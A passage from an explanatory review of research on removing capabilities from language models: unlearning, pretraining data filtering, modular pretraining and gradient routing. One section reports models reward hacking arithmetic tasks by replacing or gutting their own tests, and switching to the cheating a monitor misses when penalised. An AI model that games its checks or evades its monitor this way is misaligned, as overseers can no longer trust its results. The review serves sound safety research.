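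1. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia text. Each model began with ordinary training and switched to Selective Gradient Masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps.
2. They left the reserved weights in place, because they wanted models with different degrees of entanglement, not models without biology.
3. They compared the final-layer hidden states for biology articles with those for unrelated articles. On all three of their measures, the two groups moved further apart as the share of masked training rose, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.
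4. They ran three unlearning methods on every model, without telling the methods which weights were reserved.

They then compared the models after each had forgotten the same amount, measured as a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. The table shows how much less the loss on unrelated text rose in the least entangled models than in the most entangled one.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to retained knowledge |
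|---|---|---|
| WGA | Makes biology text less likely while training on other text | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | Pushes hidden states for biology towards random directions | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | Trains on other text while moving the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times lower |

The result is clearest for WGA, where the three models with the most masked training did far better than the other three. For WDR, the margins of error overlap. WDR never trains on biology text, so it can make little use of the separation, which may explain the small effect. RMU did very little damage to any model, so a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% masked training did better than its entanglement would predict.

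Medicine, chemistry and earth science were a harder test because none of the methods protected these subjects by training on them. WGA again did about a quarter as much damage in the less entangled models. WDR also did less damage in those models, but the error ranges overlapped. RMU showed no clear ordering.

This is some evidence that the planted-fact experiments seemed to disagree because *LACUNA* stored wanted and unwanted details in separate weights and Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not. Even when a developer knows exactly where a behaviour is, removing it can badly damage anything useful that depends on the same structure.

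Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. Location is one such property. More of the less entangled models' training had put biology into the reserved weights, so the unlearning methods may have benefited from having it concentrated there, even though they weren't given its location. The study also didn't retrain the models after unlearning, so it shows how much damage removal does but not how long removal lasts.

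### Leaving the harmful text out

Filtering pretraining data requires someone to identify the harmful text, but not to know a location in the network. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. When they filtered out whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they filtered out individual tokens, the equivalent was a seven-thousandth of the compute. Token filtering works better because medical passages also appear in documents about other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

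Models trained on filtered text can also resist deliberate retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models that still resisted it after 10,000 fine-tuning steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found much less resistance for medicine. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, a fifth of the training text, before training a model with about a billion parameters. Fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers then made it as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered model.

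The two studies set different targets for recovery. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had learned from educational web pages, so it was probably not very good at predicting research papers, and a little fine-tuning on papers would be enough to match it. Recovering usable knowledge of biological threats is harder. A claim that a model is "resistant to fine-tuning" therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker has to recover.

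Glarou and Jaggi improved on filtering by adding one step after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps to make the model less likely to produce some of the removed documents. Matching the unfiltered model then took 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. Token filtering required 230,000 tokens, and RMU, applied to the filtered model after training, required 150,000. The model's loss on general text hardly changed. The new method's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared with further fine-tuning, and 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. Still, the results show that a training method can make removal last longer without assigning the unwanted knowledge to a particular part of the model.

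When the labels are complete, gradient routing has little advantage over filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave models with up to 5 billion parameters a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module had about the same effect as leaving the subject out of training. A simpler method, which trained a model on filtered text and then trained a small add-on for each subject, had about the same effect too.

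Routing did better than filtering when Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models with half of the labels hidden. After deletion, the routed model predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. The difference is large, but an ordinary model has already learned a good deal about virology by the 60% point.

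### Changing one's mind

Both approaches require the developer to decide what is unwanted before pretraining, which is the most expensive stage of building a model. If a new kind of misuse is discovered a year later, the model will have no module for it that can be deleted, so the developer must train again or fall back on unlearning.

Routing also makes it easier to restore a capability. A developer who has filtered virology out of the training data and later wants a model for vaccine researchers needs another training run, whereas a developer with a virology module can leave it in. Each of the four modules in Roland and colleagues' models can be kept or removed, so a single training run gives sixteen combinations.

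Keeping both options open made the full model worse at biology in *Beyond Data Filtering*. With the settings that removed biology best, the full model before deletion was only as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15% of its training. Looser settings, which let biology text change more of the shared weights, raised this to 70%. After deletion, the looser version's penalty on biology was 88%, less than that of either filter.

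Nobody has yet shown that any of this works in a large commercial model. *Beyond Data Filtering* used models of up to 254 million parameters and judged them by how well they predicted text, not by what they could help someone do. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive instruction tuning and safety training. In a post about the work, they also ask whether some harmful knowledge is so entangled with useful knowledge that even filtering can't separate them.

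### Confining a behaviour instead of a subject

Biology and Spanish are easy to recognise from the text, but a behaviour can appear in any subject, which makes it harder to label and perhaps harder to confine. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested routing on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

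Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that required it to return a solution and a program to test it. The model was rewarded if its solution passed its own test, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by removing a check from it. A monitor detected only the replaced tests. When they penalised the cheating the monitor caught, the model stopped replacing tests and instead removed the check in about 26% of its attempts.

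For routing, Ward and colleagues froze the original model and added two sets of neurons to every MLP layer, one of them removable. Attempts that the monitor flagged could change only the removable set, while all other attempts could change both. The reward was the same whether or not an attempt was flagged, so the model gained nothing by hiding its cheating from the monitor. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, and almost never after the removable neurons were deleted. It also solved more puzzles in a version of the task that made cheating impossible, with a success rate about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

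They also ran the control that the Wikipedia experiment lacked. When they trained the same two sets of neurons without routing and deleted one set, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts. Deleting neurons was therefore not enough to remove the cheating; training had to put it in those neurons first.

This experiment is weaker evidence for absorption. The model could already earn the full reward with the kind of cheating that the monitor detected, so training put little pressure on it to find other kinds, and there was almost no undetected cheating to absorb. In some tests with a much smaller model, undetected cheating did appear throughout training, and deletion still removed much of it. But Ward and colleagues did not find the clear difference in gradient sizes that *Beyond Data Filtering* had reported. They also report that the removable neurons sometimes learn part of the wanted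 task, which is lost with them, and that what these neurons learn from detected cheating sometimes doesn't extend to other forms.

A larger test used recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings included cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the recordings and then gave it 99 new tasks with an instruction to cheat. The routed model never cheated. The original model cheated on about 30% of the tasks, as did a model trained with every cheating example removed. A model with the same added neurons but no routing cheated on about 80%. Without the instruction to cheat, most of the methods did about equally well. Each result comes from a single training run.

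The cheating rate of zero is better than filtering achieved, but the tendency to cheat can't have been erased, because the original weights were frozen and the model cheated on 30% of the tasks when it used only those weights. Something in the neurons that Ward and colleagues kept must be counteracting that tendency. Routing during fine-tuning can confine what the model learns at that stage, but it doesn't move what the model learned earlier.

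### Whether toxicity can be confined

Models learn toxicity mainly in pretraining, so routing would have to start then to erase it. None of these experiments tested this. Labels are easy to get because classifiers already score text for toxicity, and absorption might compensate for some of the insults the classifiers miss.

A toxicity classifier's false positives could do more harm in routing than in filtering. These classifiers tend to mistake African American English for toxicity, and a filter with that bias removes the mislabelled text from the training data. Routing with the same bias would teach the dialect to the part of the model that the developer plans to delete. Through absorption, that part could also learn the dialect from unlabelled text, so deleting it might remove more of the dialect than the classifier had mislabelled.

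Removing toxic text from the training data also risks removing a model's ability to recognise toxicity. Rathi and Radford cite studies in which models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were less toxic but harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. They found the reverse for medicine, where models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. The subjects may differ because noticing that a question is medical takes little medical knowledge, while telling an insult from a quotation, a joke between friends or a reclaimed slur takes considerable knowledge of how people use abusive language.

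Orgad and colleagues' deletions suggest that producing harmful content and recognising it are at least partly separable after training. Selective Gradient Masking would not separate them by default, because everything the model learned from labelled toxic text, including how to recognise it, would go into the reserved weights and be lost when those weights were deleted. A developer could keep the weights in a version used only for moderation and delete them from the public one, but the public version would still need to recognise abuse to respond to it well.

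One of Rathi and Radford's two kinds of token filtering may suit toxicity better. It leaves the unwanted tokens in the text as context but never trains the model to predict them. Rathi and Radford point out that the model may still learn something about those tokens from the context, which is a drawback when the aim is to keep out medical knowledge. For toxicity this could be an advantage, because the model would learn what an insult means from the replies that follow it, without being trained to write one.
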